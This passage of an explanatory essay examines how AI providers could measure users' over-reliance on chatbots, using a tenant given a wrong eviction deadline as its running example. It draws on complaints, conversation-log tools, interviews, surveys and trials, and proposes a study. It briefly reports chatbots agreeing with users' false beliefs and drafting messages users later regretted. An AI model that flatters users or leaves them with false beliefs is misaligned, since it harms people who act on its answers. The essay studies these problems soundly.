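- It quotes a sentence that is not on the linked page.
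- An adviser or a court rejects a deadline it gave.

The notice includes counts to show how small the samples are. With 32 errors in 100 answers, the true error rate for regional deadlines could plausibly be from 24% to 42%. Even 24% is far too high for eviction advice, so the charity can act without a larger test. Reporting only the overall accuracy of 91% would have hidden the problem.

Showing that the chatbot is safe takes far more testing. The tenant could lose £5,000, and a phone call to check the answer costs £20, so the tenant should act without checking only if the answer is at least 99.6% likely to be right. For the charity to be 95% confident that the chatbot meets that standard, the chatbot would have to answer about 750 eviction-deadline questions in a row without an error. Few charities could run a test that large, so under the notice, every eviction case goes to a person.

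The notice appears beside the answer because most people won't look for it elsewhere. Researchers have not tested this notice, and its error rates are averages, so the tenant can't use them to tell whether the answer she received is wrong. If the chatbot can also estimate its confidence in each answer, the charity should use both the notice and the estimates.

### Reasons an operator might keep it quiet

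Cost is one reason. Suppose the chatbot receives 100 questions a month about regional deadlines, and an adviser spends 15 minutes on each. That takes 25 hours, or £500 at £20 an hour. Without the adviser, about 32 tenants would receive a wrong deadline. If one of them lost her home as a result, at a cost of £5,000, her loss would be ten times the cost of the adviser. But she would bear that loss herself, while the charity pays for the adviser. A charity that exists to help tenants should count both costs. A company selling a cheap legal app may count only its own, unless it expects a court to make it pay for users' losses, as the tribunal did with Air Canada.

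An operator may also worry that a written notice proves it knew about the errors. That is a serious risk if the operator records a 32% error rate and lets the chatbot keep answering those questions. Not checking is also risky. The Canadian tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. An operator that found the weakness and stopped the chatbot from answering those questions would probably be in a stronger position than one that never checked.

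The charity also competes with general chatbots. People tend to prefer firm answers, so a tenant who gets no date from the charity may ask a general chatbot, which may answer "14 days" without any warning. This is probably the best argument for staying silent, and it is also why the notice gives her a safe date to plan for instead of just refusing. Some tenants may also start to distrust the charity chatbot's good answers about forms and legal terms. Separate error rates should limit this, though the charity would have to test whether they do.

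Finally, the notice will go out of date. An AI researcher told Balayn and colleagues that some customers did not know the models in their products kept changing, so they never adjusted their trust. The provider can announce updates in advance and say which types of question the model now answers more or less reliably.

The provider could also require operators, as a condition of use, to tell users about known weaknesses, just as Anthropic already requires them to disclose that a chatbot is an AI. Ready-made wording would reduce the work for a small charity. However, a provider that listed its model's failures when its rivals did not might lose customers. A law requiring every provider to report error rates by type of question would remove most of that disadvantage.

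## Can a provider see the size of the problem in its own data?

A provider can report error rates only if it knows them. It already has complaints, ratings and conversation logs. But complaints and ratings depend on users noticing errors, and the logs contain little sign that an answer was wrong if the user believed it.

### The arithmetic of complaints

The provider receives a complaint only if an answer is wrong, the user notices and the user bothers to report it. So

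complaints = answers × share wrong × share noticed × share reported.

Suppose two chatbots each give 100,000 answers.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are wrong | 2% | 10% |
| Wrong answers | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of wrong answers that users notice | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong answers noticed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of noticed errors that users report | 10% | 10% |
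| **Complaints** | **100** | **100** |
| **Unnoticed errors** | **1,000** | **9,000** |

A provider with 100 complaints can't tell which of these chatbots it has. B's figures are plausible for users without expertise. In the medical experiment by Shekar and colleagues, readers rejected only about 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers.

Trends in complaints can mislead too. Suppose the provider of chatbot B halves its error rate and adds links to official pages, so that users notice 30% of the remaining errors. Complaints rise from 100 to 150, although unnoticed errors fall from 9,000 to 3,500. If the provider instead polishes the prose and users notice only 5% of errors, complaints fall to 50 while unnoticed errors rise to 9,500.

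The provider could estimate the share of wrong answers by having experts check a random sample. In 1,000 answers from each, they would find about 20 errors for A and 100 for B. But the experts would have to read people's conversations about evictions and illnesses, and the provider still wouldn't know how many errors users noticed. It would know that B's users complain about 1% of errors, but they could be noticing a tenth of the errors and reporting a tenth of those, or noticing every error and reporting 1%.

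*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses an AI agent to look for unnoticed errors in the logs. The agent labels a failure "visible" if the user reacts to it, for example by correcting the answer or repeating the request, and "invisible" if the user carries on or even thanks the chatbot. This works when the conversation contains evidence of the failure, as when the chatbot silently drops one of the user's requirements. A wrong eviction deadline is harder to detect because the agent needs the correct rule for that region. If it learnt the same wrong rule as the chatbot, it will probably label the conversation a success.

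### How a provider studies logs without reading them

Anthropic studies conversation logs with a tool called Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio). According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about each one, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user. The tool counts the multiple-choice answers and groups the free-text answers by similarity, and Claude writes a description of each group. The tool then drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and researchers see only the descriptions and counts.

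For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) used its tool on 9,830 conversations from one week in January to look for signs that people were using AI well. Only 11 of the 24 behaviours on its list can be seen in a conversation. The other 13 include considering the consequences of sharing what the AI wrote. Anthropic says these 13 are arguably some of the most consequential, and plans to study them with qualitative methods.

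About one conversation in eight produced a document, a program or something similar. In those conversations, people gave more instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning.

One explanation is that a polished document looks finished, so people stop questioning it. Anthropic also suggests that facts may matter less in these tasks, as when someone designs a screen layout, or that people may check the work elsewhere, by running the program or showing the draft to a colleague. The first explanation would be worrying and the last reassuring, but the logs don't show which is right.

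The sample also included only conversations with several exchanges, so it would exclude a tenant who asks for her deadline, reads "14 days" and leaves.

### Directing the work is not checking it

In a pilot programme in 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers design their own studies with this tool. For *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations on Claude's consumer website from April and May. They had the tool rate how serious each task was, based on whether mistakes could be undone, who would see the result and how much damage an error could do.

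Of the conversations with a task to rate, 44% were "consequential" and another 12% "high stakes". Anthropic summarizes this as over half of conversations involving consequential work, but about a third of conversations had no task to rate, so the share of all conversations is nearer 37%. Legal and financial guidance was the most serious category, with about 24% of its conversations rated high stakes.

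Other results look reassuring. The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations. People most often adapted what Claude wrote, and they used it unchanged less often when the stakes were higher.

| Main response to the output | Lowest stakes | Consequential | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted it | 46% | 60% | 52% |
| Used it unchanged | 21% | – | 13% |
| Asked for explanation or detail | – | 11% | 21% |

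But someone can direct the work closely without checking whether it is right. The tenant could ask for a letter to the court, then tell the chatbot to make it more formal, add her address and cut the second paragraph. She would be leading and adapting throughout, but the letter could still rely on the wrong deadline.

Shao and colleagues interpret the last row in two ways. In their results, they say that people examine high-stakes output most closely before relying on it. In their conclusion, they worry that people are adapting and criticising less, which could weaken human oversight where it matters most. Both readings fit the numbers, because a tenant who asks "Can you explain the 14 days?" may doubt the answer, or may have accepted it and want to know what to do next.

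They also looked for "friction", meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, and found it in 49.7% of conversations. The tool attributed 8.3% of these cases to hallucination, or about 4% of all conversations. A false answer that the user believes usually causes no friction during the conversation, so this 4% is not the hallucination rate.

Public logs have a similar gap. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message. When the answer contained something to check, users asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. The rest carried on, though some of them may have checked on another website. The study excluded answers that received no reply, so it also misses the tenant who reads "14 days" and leaves.

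Biswas and Lin also report rare data on hedges outside the laboratory. The likelihood of users checking an answer, relative to accepting it, was 1.10 times as high when the answer expressed uncertainty as when it did not. The difference is small, and it may exist only because the hedges appeared on harder questions.

### Why misled users give good ratings

Many chatbots let people rate an answer with a thumbs up or down. These ratings reflect what the user believes at the time. The tenant may give the clear reply "You have 14 days" a thumbs up that evening, then find out the following week that the limit was seven.

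Average ratings can therefore hide errors, just as complaints can. Suppose 90% of users approve of an answer they believe and 10% approve of one they know is wrong. Chatbots A and B would both have an approval rate of 89.2%, because each has 1,000 noticed errors in 100,000 answers. Users would believe B's other 9,000 errors and rate them the same as correct answers.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found evidence of this in ratings of Claude. They studied conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. They estimated how common these were using 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate over about a year.

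Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these outcomes had above-average approval. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. Approval was again above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the AI's words against their own values. Some of these users had sent messages the AI drafted to partners or relatives, then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

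The difference makes sense if approval depends on whether users know that something has gone wrong. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them, so they had no reason to be unhappy with the chatbot, whereas the people who regretted a message knew there was a problem. However, approval in the second group was low partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and someone who has just blamed a chatbot for a mistake is unlikely to give it a thumbs up.

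The study has other limits:

- People chose whether to leave a rating, and those who do may differ from other users.
- Each rating covered a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which answer the user liked.
- Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more accurate reply.

The false beliefs in this study were also unlike the tenant's. Many were about conspiracies, spiritual missions or what another person was thinking, and the AI more often agreed with what the user already believed than made something up. Those users may have liked being agreed with, but the tenant had no prior belief about her deadline. The reason to expect a good rating from her is therefore based more on the timing than on this study.

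Because providers can train on ratings, Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind Anthropic uses to score answers in training. They used 360 invented prompts designed to tempt Claude into these behaviours. Selecting the answers the model scored highest didn't make the behaviours much more or less common. Its scores therefore didn't reflect the users' apparent preference, but they didn't correct for it either.

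They also found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of the December conversations and taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. They consider these lower bounds, since people rarely return to tell a chatbot that its advice went badly. Even if the tenant did return and wrote "The court says I'm too late," the analysis would miss the connection to the earlier advice, because it treated each conversation separately.

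### Conversations that nobody counts

The housing charity's tenants would not have appeared in Anthropic's pilot programme, which covered people using Claude directly on consumer plans and excluded customers who build on the model through its programming interface. A provider could study some of those customers' traffic if its contracts allowed, but the text of an exchange doesn't show whether the charity's page displayed a warning beside the answer, or whether the tenant then rang the advice line. The charity could find out both, but it may have nobody to analyse its logs.

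In the pilot, Anthropic also removed or redacted some groups of conversations that described how users got around its safeguards. For the Stanford study, these groups made up 4.28% of conversations, too few to change the main results. The minimum group size may matter more for measuring over-reliance because, although it protects privacy, it hides obscure topics, where models probably make many of their remaining mistakes. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially in future studies.

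Outsiders have few ways to check what companies publish because, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), company reports contain only summary statistics that other researchers can't re-analyse. They instead collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations. With such histories, researchers can in principle link advice a person received to a complaint they made weeks later.

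The AI Observatory project combines seven existing collections of conversations that users agreed to share. It has 24,521 conversations with 52 models, according to Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Anka Reuel, who co-leads the project, told Guo that no independent source exists to corroborate the companies' reports.

Researchers can read shared conversations and check their labels, but the people who share them may not be typical users. The provider's own sample is far larger and closer to ordinary use, but nobody else can read it.

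### Labels that nobody can check

The provider's own researchers don't read the conversations either when they use a tool like Anthropic Insights. They rely on Claude's answers to their questions, and Anthropic says a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories. Such errors are "hard to catch" because nobody can compare the categories with the conversations. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford researchers' results because it suspected its wording had produced misleading descriptions.

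In the pilot, Shao and colleagues tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations they could read. For each question, they labelled ten conversations by hand and compared their labels with a model's. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers rewrote the questions until agreement on those conversations reached 100%. A perfect score on ten new conversations would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%, and this score is weaker evidence because it came from the same conversations they had used to improve the questions. Some questions that worked on WildChat also failed on Claude's logs, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

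Sharma and colleagues did more to validate their classifier, which came within one severity level of the human rating over 95% of the time. But the scale had only four levels, from "none" to "severe", so a classifier that always chose "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

The tool can also exaggerate problems. Anthropic warns that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if the question requires one, and may label a correct answer "overconfidence" just because it has no hedge, which would be a serious error in a study of over-trust. Anthropic's published accuracy figures come from questions about a conversation's topic, and it says nobody should cite them for questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions. It also advises researchers not to use the tool's descriptions to estimate how common a harm is.

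Small labelling errors can obscure how common a rare problem is. Suppose 2% of conversations involve over-reliance, and a classifier flags half of those and 3% of the others. It flags 3.9% of all conversations, and about three-quarters of the flags are false alarms. If over-reliance then doubles to 4%, the flagged share rises only to 4.9%. A provider could easily attribute that modest increase to a change in what people were asking about.

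### Signs of over-reliance in what people do

The best evidence that behaviour can reveal over-reliance comes from Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They gave 77 people a chatbot based on GPT-4 and three tasks: ranking items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article and planning a trip to Copenhagen. They had instructed the chatbot to make particular mistakes and defend them if challenged, so they could score over-reliance from the final work, for example by counting how many of the 20 planted errors ended up in the travel plan.

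A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting in the chat and on the page where people did the task. Software then grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers compared the groups with people's scores and found five patterns.

| Pattern | More over-reliance | Less over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Pasted 5 or 6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted 1 to 3 times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
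| Starting | – | Read the task carefully before using the chatbot |
| Consulting | Went back to the chatbot for each decision | Read its answer, then worked alone |
| Editing | Moved large blocks of text | Changed particular words and sentences |
| Hesitating | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | – |

The hesitation pattern is the hardest to interpret from chat logs. These people raised their doubts with questions like "But there is no air on the moon?" In the chat alone they would look careful, and Biswas and Lin's method would probably count such messages as checking or challenging. But they were asking the same chatbot that had made the error, and one said afterwards that it "convinced me". The pattern comes from only nine people, and a chatbot without such instructions might have admitted its mistake.

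Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance. The same behaviour can also have other causes, such as the 15-minute time limit or a lack of interest in the task. Copying a whole paragraph is over-reliance only if the paragraph is wrong. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew where they were, but a provider would see the same copying from someone who sensibly accepted a good answer.

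A provider would also need to see both the chat and the document where the user pastes the text, but it can usually record only the chat. A company that offers the chatbot inside a word processor could see much more, and might use frequent pasting as a cue to highlight names and numbers for checking, as Liu and colleagues suggest. That would do little for someone seeking advice, such as the tenant, who doesn't paste "14 days" anywhere. She writes the date on her calendar and closes the page, as she would if the answer were right.

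## What can providers learn by talking to end users?

The simplest way to find out what the tenant did with the answer after she closed the page is to ask her. In interviews and surveys, many people say they worry about wrong AI answers, and many admit to using an answer without checking it. But these replies can't show how often people accept wrong answers without noticing, which researchers can measure only when they know the right answers.

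### Interviews about what happens after the chat

Anthropic (2025) built a tool called Anthropic Interviewer to learn how people used Claude's output after a conversation and how they felt about it, because its analysis of logs covered only the conversations themselves. Claude drafts an interview plan based on the researchers' goals and hypotheses, and the researchers edit it. Claude then interviews each person in writing for 10 to 15 minutes and adapts its follow-up questions to the replies. A researcher then analyses the transcripts with Claude's help, and another AI tool counts how many people raised each theme.

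The company tested the tool on 1,250 professionals from crowdworking platforms. They included 125 scientists, 125 people in creative jobs and 1,000 people from the general workforce. Anthropic published the transcripts with the participants' consent, so outsiders can check its interpretation of them, which they can't do with its conversation logs.

Concerns about trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI in 79% of the scientists' interviews. That figure may be high partly because the interview plan for scientists included trust and barriers to adoption. An information security researcher said that having to double-check every detail "kind of defeats the purpose" of using an AI agent. A mathematician reported saving no time after verifying the output. These scientists knew how to check an answer and objected to the time it took, whereas the tenant may not know how to check hers.

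The interviews also gave a different picture from the logs of how people work with AI. Of the participants, 65% described AI's main role as collaborating with them and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's logs, 47% of tasks were collaborative and 49% were handed over to Claude. The company suggests several possible reasons:

- The interviewees may have differed from the people in the logs.
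- They may use other companies' chatbots for different tasks.
- They may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, so that the logs make their work look more automated than it is.
- They may describe their habits inaccurately, or see their work with AI as more collaborative than it is.

The interview figure is also a percentage of people, while the log figure is a percentage of tasks, so the two could differ even if everyone described their habits correctly. Suppose everyone does the same number of tasks, 65% of people collaborate on 60% of theirs, and the other 35% collaborate on 25% of theirs. Then about 48% of all tasks are collaborative, even though 65% of people can truthfully say that they mainly collaborate.

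Anthropic can't tell which of these explanations is right while the interviews and logs come from different people. It plans to interview scientists who receive its research grants and compare their accounts with their Claude conversations. Both sources would then cover the same people, but neither would show which of Claude's answers were wrong.

### Worrying about errors and noticing them

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports a much larger set of interviews, with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries during one week in December 2025. The interviewer asked what they most wanted from AI, and later whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". The most common worry was unreliability, which 27% of people raised, followed by jobs and the economy at 22%.

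Anthropic also counted how many people discussed certain benefits and harms anywhere in the interview, and whether they had seen them for themselves.

| | Discussed it | Had seen it | Only expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves decisions | 22% | 19% | 3% |
| Unreliability spoils decisions | 37% | 29% | 8% |

The company compared five pairs of benefits and harms, and this was the only pair in which more people discussed the harm.

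The interviews don't show that people who worry this much know how far to trust AI. All of the interviewees were active Claude users, and anyone who had given up on chatbots because of their mistakes was unlikely to take part. Such people may be common. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that about half never used chatbots and that most of those non-users gave possible inaccuracies as a reason. The interviews therefore missed many of the people who trust AI least, some of whom may be rejecting advice that would help them.

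People who worry about AI errors may not check for them. The tenant could tell an interviewer that chatbots make things up and still write "14 days" on her calendar without checking it. Anthropic's main questions were about people's hopes and fears for AI, not what they did after reading a particular answer.

Finally, interviews, like complaints, cover only the errors that people noticed. Suppose a user asks 200 questions, the chatbot gets 20 of them wrong, and she notices two. She can truthfully say that AI has misled her and that this worries her. But the chatbot seems to her to be right 99% of the time, when it is actually right 90% of the time, so she trusts it too much despite her worry.

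This may also explain an odd result for lawyers. Nearly half had come across AI's unreliability themselves, yet they also reported the highest rate of better decisions, possibly because a lawyer can recognise a false legal rule and discard it. If so, a group may report more errors because it is better at spotting them, not because it receives more. A provider that compared lawyers' reports with tenants' could wrongly conclude that its model gives tenants more reliable legal advice.

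### What surveys ask about trust and checking

Representative surveys include light users and non-users, but most ask about trust in words that researchers can't compare with a model's accuracy. Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, surveyed 5,111 US adults for Pew in October 2025. Of those who ever got health information from chatbots, 18% called it extremely or very accurate, 58% somewhat accurate, and 23% not too accurate or not at all accurate. Of those who got information from doctors and other health care providers, 65% called it extremely or very accurate.

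Someone who calls a chatbot "somewhat accurate" may expect it to be right 60% of the time or 95% of the time. For many current models, 60% would be too low and 95% could be too high, so a provider can't tell from this answer whether the person trusts the chatbot too much.

Among people who often used chatbots for health information, 45% called it highly accurate, compared with 13% of less frequent users. Frequent users may have learnt from experience that the answers are good. Or people who already trusted chatbots may use them more, and frequent users may miss most of the errors. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for safety. Half of all the adults surveyed said it was at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information from any source was accurate.

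A survey by West Health and the polling company Gallup shows that trust and behaviour are only loosely connected. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report on more than 5,500 US adults surveyed between October and December 2025. West Health and Gallup asked how much people "trust or distrust the accuracy" of health information and advice from AI tools (the question appears in their *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information*). Among those who had used AI for this purpose in the past 30 days, 33% trusted it, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither. Only 4% trusted it strongly.

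Yet 14% of these recent users said that the AI's information or advice had led them to skip a visit to a health care provider in those 30 days. So at least 10% had skipped a visit without strongly trusting the advice. Some of the visits may have been unnecessary, so the figure doesn't measure over-reliance. But an AI provider that saw only the trust ratings might wrongly conclude that few people would act on its AI's advice. The trust question was also about AI tools in general, whereas participants in laboratory experiments saw particular answers and accepted most of the wrong ones.

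Questions about whether users check AI output come closer to measuring behaviour. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. These included more than 32,000 workers, according to University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Media and Events* page. The survey asked employees and students how often they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and among those who used AI, 66% of employees and 76% of students said they had done so.

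These percentages include people who answered "rarely". Of the students, 27% chose "rarely" and 49% chose "sometimes" or a more frequent option. Someone who checked 199 answers and accepted one without checking would count the same as someone who never checked anything. Not checking an answer is also often sensible, as with the tenant's question about recycling day. Researchers would learn more by asking people about the last answer on which a mistake would have cost them money or harmed their health.

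The study also found that employees who trusted AI more at work examined its output less critically, after allowing for factors such as their knowledge of AI. This correlation fits the rule for when a check is worth making. Employees with AI training were more likely than those without it to evaluate AI output regularly and think about its limits (53% compared with 40%), but they were also more likely to report careless or inappropriate use (63% compared with 46%). Training may make people better at recognising their own lapses, or it may make them overconfident, but self-reports can't show which.

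### Trials with known right answers

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how people use chatbots on medical questions with known answers. They gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that explained their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models or any source they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website.

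The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 65% | 49% | 56% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 66% | 67% | 73% |

Participants who used the models did far worse than the models alone. With each of the three models, fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right level of care. People without a model chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

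The models lost accuracy partly because people didn't tell them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant began with only some of the information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also reacted inconsistently to small differences in wording. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

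Participants also failed to use correct suggestions. In roughly a third of conversations, the model named a relevant condition but the participant's final answer included no relevant conditions. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were right, so participants did barely better than picking at random from the model's suggestions.

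Over-trust doesn't explain most of this, since many people failed to use correct information the model had given them. Interviewing participants would probably not have revealed the problem, because they didn't know which symptoms to mention or which suggestion to keep. A provider's own tests might not reveal it either. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

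The trial is a limited guide to current chatbots because the researchers collected the data in 2024, using models that are now old, and the participants were imagining symptoms rather than suffering from them. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but many still don't ask for the facts they need. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases reconstructed from medical conversations and other sources. When the right next step was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, even with a prompt that described the task. No patients took part, so the test can't show whether people would have supplied the missing facts unasked.

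### A study the charity and its provider could run

Interviews, surveys and trials each leave out something a provider needs to know. The housing charity and its provider could combine them to find out how often tenants think the chatbot is right, how often it is right, and what tenants do with its answers. The study below is a proposal with invented figures.

| Part | What it measures | Who runs it | Main limit |
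|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation question | How often tenants think the chatbot is right | The charity | Some tenants will skip it or guess |
| Audit | How often the chatbot is right | The charity's advisers | Advisers' time and access to private conversations |
| Follow-up | What tenants did with an answer | The charity | Consent, memory and few wrong answers |
| Test with planted errors | Over-reliance and under-reliance | University researchers | Volunteers have no home at stake |

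The chatbot asks each tenant how accurate she expects it to be on one type of question, for example, "Out of 100 answers this chatbot gives about repairs and deposits, how many do you think are right?" It should offer "I don't know" as a reply, because some people will otherwise type 50 when they have no idea. It must ask before the tenant sees any error rates, or her reply will only repeat what the charity has told her.

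The charity then compares the replies with its audit. In the earlier example, advisers marked 800 answers and found 91% right overall. Suppose the tenants' average expectations are as follows.

| Type of question | Tenants expect | Audit found | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a legal term | 92% | 98% | −6 |
| Which form to use | 92% | 94% | −2 |
| Repairs and deposits | 91% | 90% | +1 |
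| Deadlines that are the same everywhere | 90% | 94% | −4 |
| Deadlines that differ by region | 90% | 68% | +22 |

The breakdown by subject shows that tenants trust the chatbot far too much on regional deadlines and slightly too little on most other subjects. A single question about the chatbot as a whole would miss this, because the tenants' average expectation, weighted by the number of answers in the audit, is 91%, the same as the chatbot's overall accuracy.

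The chatbot could also ask some tenants how likely the answer they just read is to be right. Once advisers have marked those answers as right or wrong, the charity can measure discrimination, meaning whether tenants gave higher ratings to the right answers than to the wrong ones.

Having two advisers each spend six minutes on each of the audit's 800 answers would take 160 hours and cost £3,200 at £20 an hour. Asking tenants for their expectations costs very little. If those expectations have a standard deviation of 20 points, 400 replies are enough to estimate the average to within about 2 points. The estimate of accuracy on regional deadlines is much less certain because it rests on only 100 marked answers, so the charity should spend any extra money on marking more answers about those deadlines.

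The advisers will find wrong answers that tenants are about to act on, and the charity must then contact those tenants immediately. It should mark answers within a day and, before the study starts, ask tenants for permission to call them. The adviser can ask what the tenant was planning to do and then correct the answer. The charity will never learn what would have happened without the call, but it can't let someone lose a deposit to complete a data set. It should also keep sending questions about regional deadlines to an adviser, as its limitation notice requires. For those questions, the audit can use answers that the chatbot generates but doesn't show to tenants.

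In a follow-up two weeks later, the charity asks tenants what they did. It should ask about particular actions, such as whether they read the quoted rule, rang anyone or sent the form, because "Did you check the answer?" encourages people to say yes. With each tenant's permission, the charity can compare the replies with its records of link clicks and calls to the advice line.

An AI interviewer could do this cheaply in many languages, but Anthropic warns that people may answer differently when they know an AI is asking about AI. Having staff make 300 calls of 15 minutes each would cost £1,500. If all 300 tenants had asked about repairs and deposits, only about 30 would have received a wrong answer, so the estimated share of them who acted on it could be off by 18 percentage points either way. The tenants who agree to a call may also be more careful than the rest. The follow-up is therefore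 better for learning why people acted as they did than for estimating how many made a mistake. For example, a tenant might explain that she took a link to mean that someone had already checked the answer.

Researchers can safely test wrong eviction deadlines only on people who aren't facing eviction. A university could give volunteers five sets of invented tenancy papers each and let them question a copy of the chatbot in their own words, as Bean's participants did. The researchers would plant a wrong deadline in the chatbot's answer for one of the five cases. Volunteers would accept each answer, reject it, or pay a small part of their fee to check it. The researchers could then count over-reliance and under-reliance, and use the fee to see whether people check more when a mistake costs more.

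The university could also compare a standing disclaimer with the charity's specific warning. With 400 volunteers in each group, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50% in the share who accept the wrong deadline. Paying all 800 volunteers £6 each for five cases would cost £4,800. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25 for at most two scenarios.

A study that deceives people needs approval from an ethics committee and a full debriefing. Researchers should tell volunteers at the start that the chatbot can make mistakes and that the full purpose of the study will be explained at the end. Before volunteers leave, researchers should show them each planted error and the correct rule, explain why the errors were hidden, and let them withdraw their data. Setting the cases in an imaginary region, with its own mock court website, would reduce the risk that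 someone later remembers a false deadline as real.

A record that links a tenant's conversation to her beliefs and later actions could reveal her debts, her health and her dispute with her landlord. The charity should keep this record, delete it after the follow-up, and give the provider only counts for each type of question. It must also tell tenants that refusing to take part won't affect the help they get. Counts can still identify someone if only one tenant in a small region asked about a rare kind of tenancy, so the charity would have to merge such cases with others.

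The marking, calls and payments come to £9,500, excluding the researchers' pay. A large provider can afford this far more easily than a small charity, so the provider should pay. It should also supply a fixed version of the model, since an update halfway through would mix the results of two chatbots. But the provider benefits if the study finds that users understand its product well, so the university should publish the plan in advance and analyse the results. The provider could then offer the same questions to operators in health and finance, and learn whether users over-trust the model across services or whether this depends on how each operator presents the model's answers.
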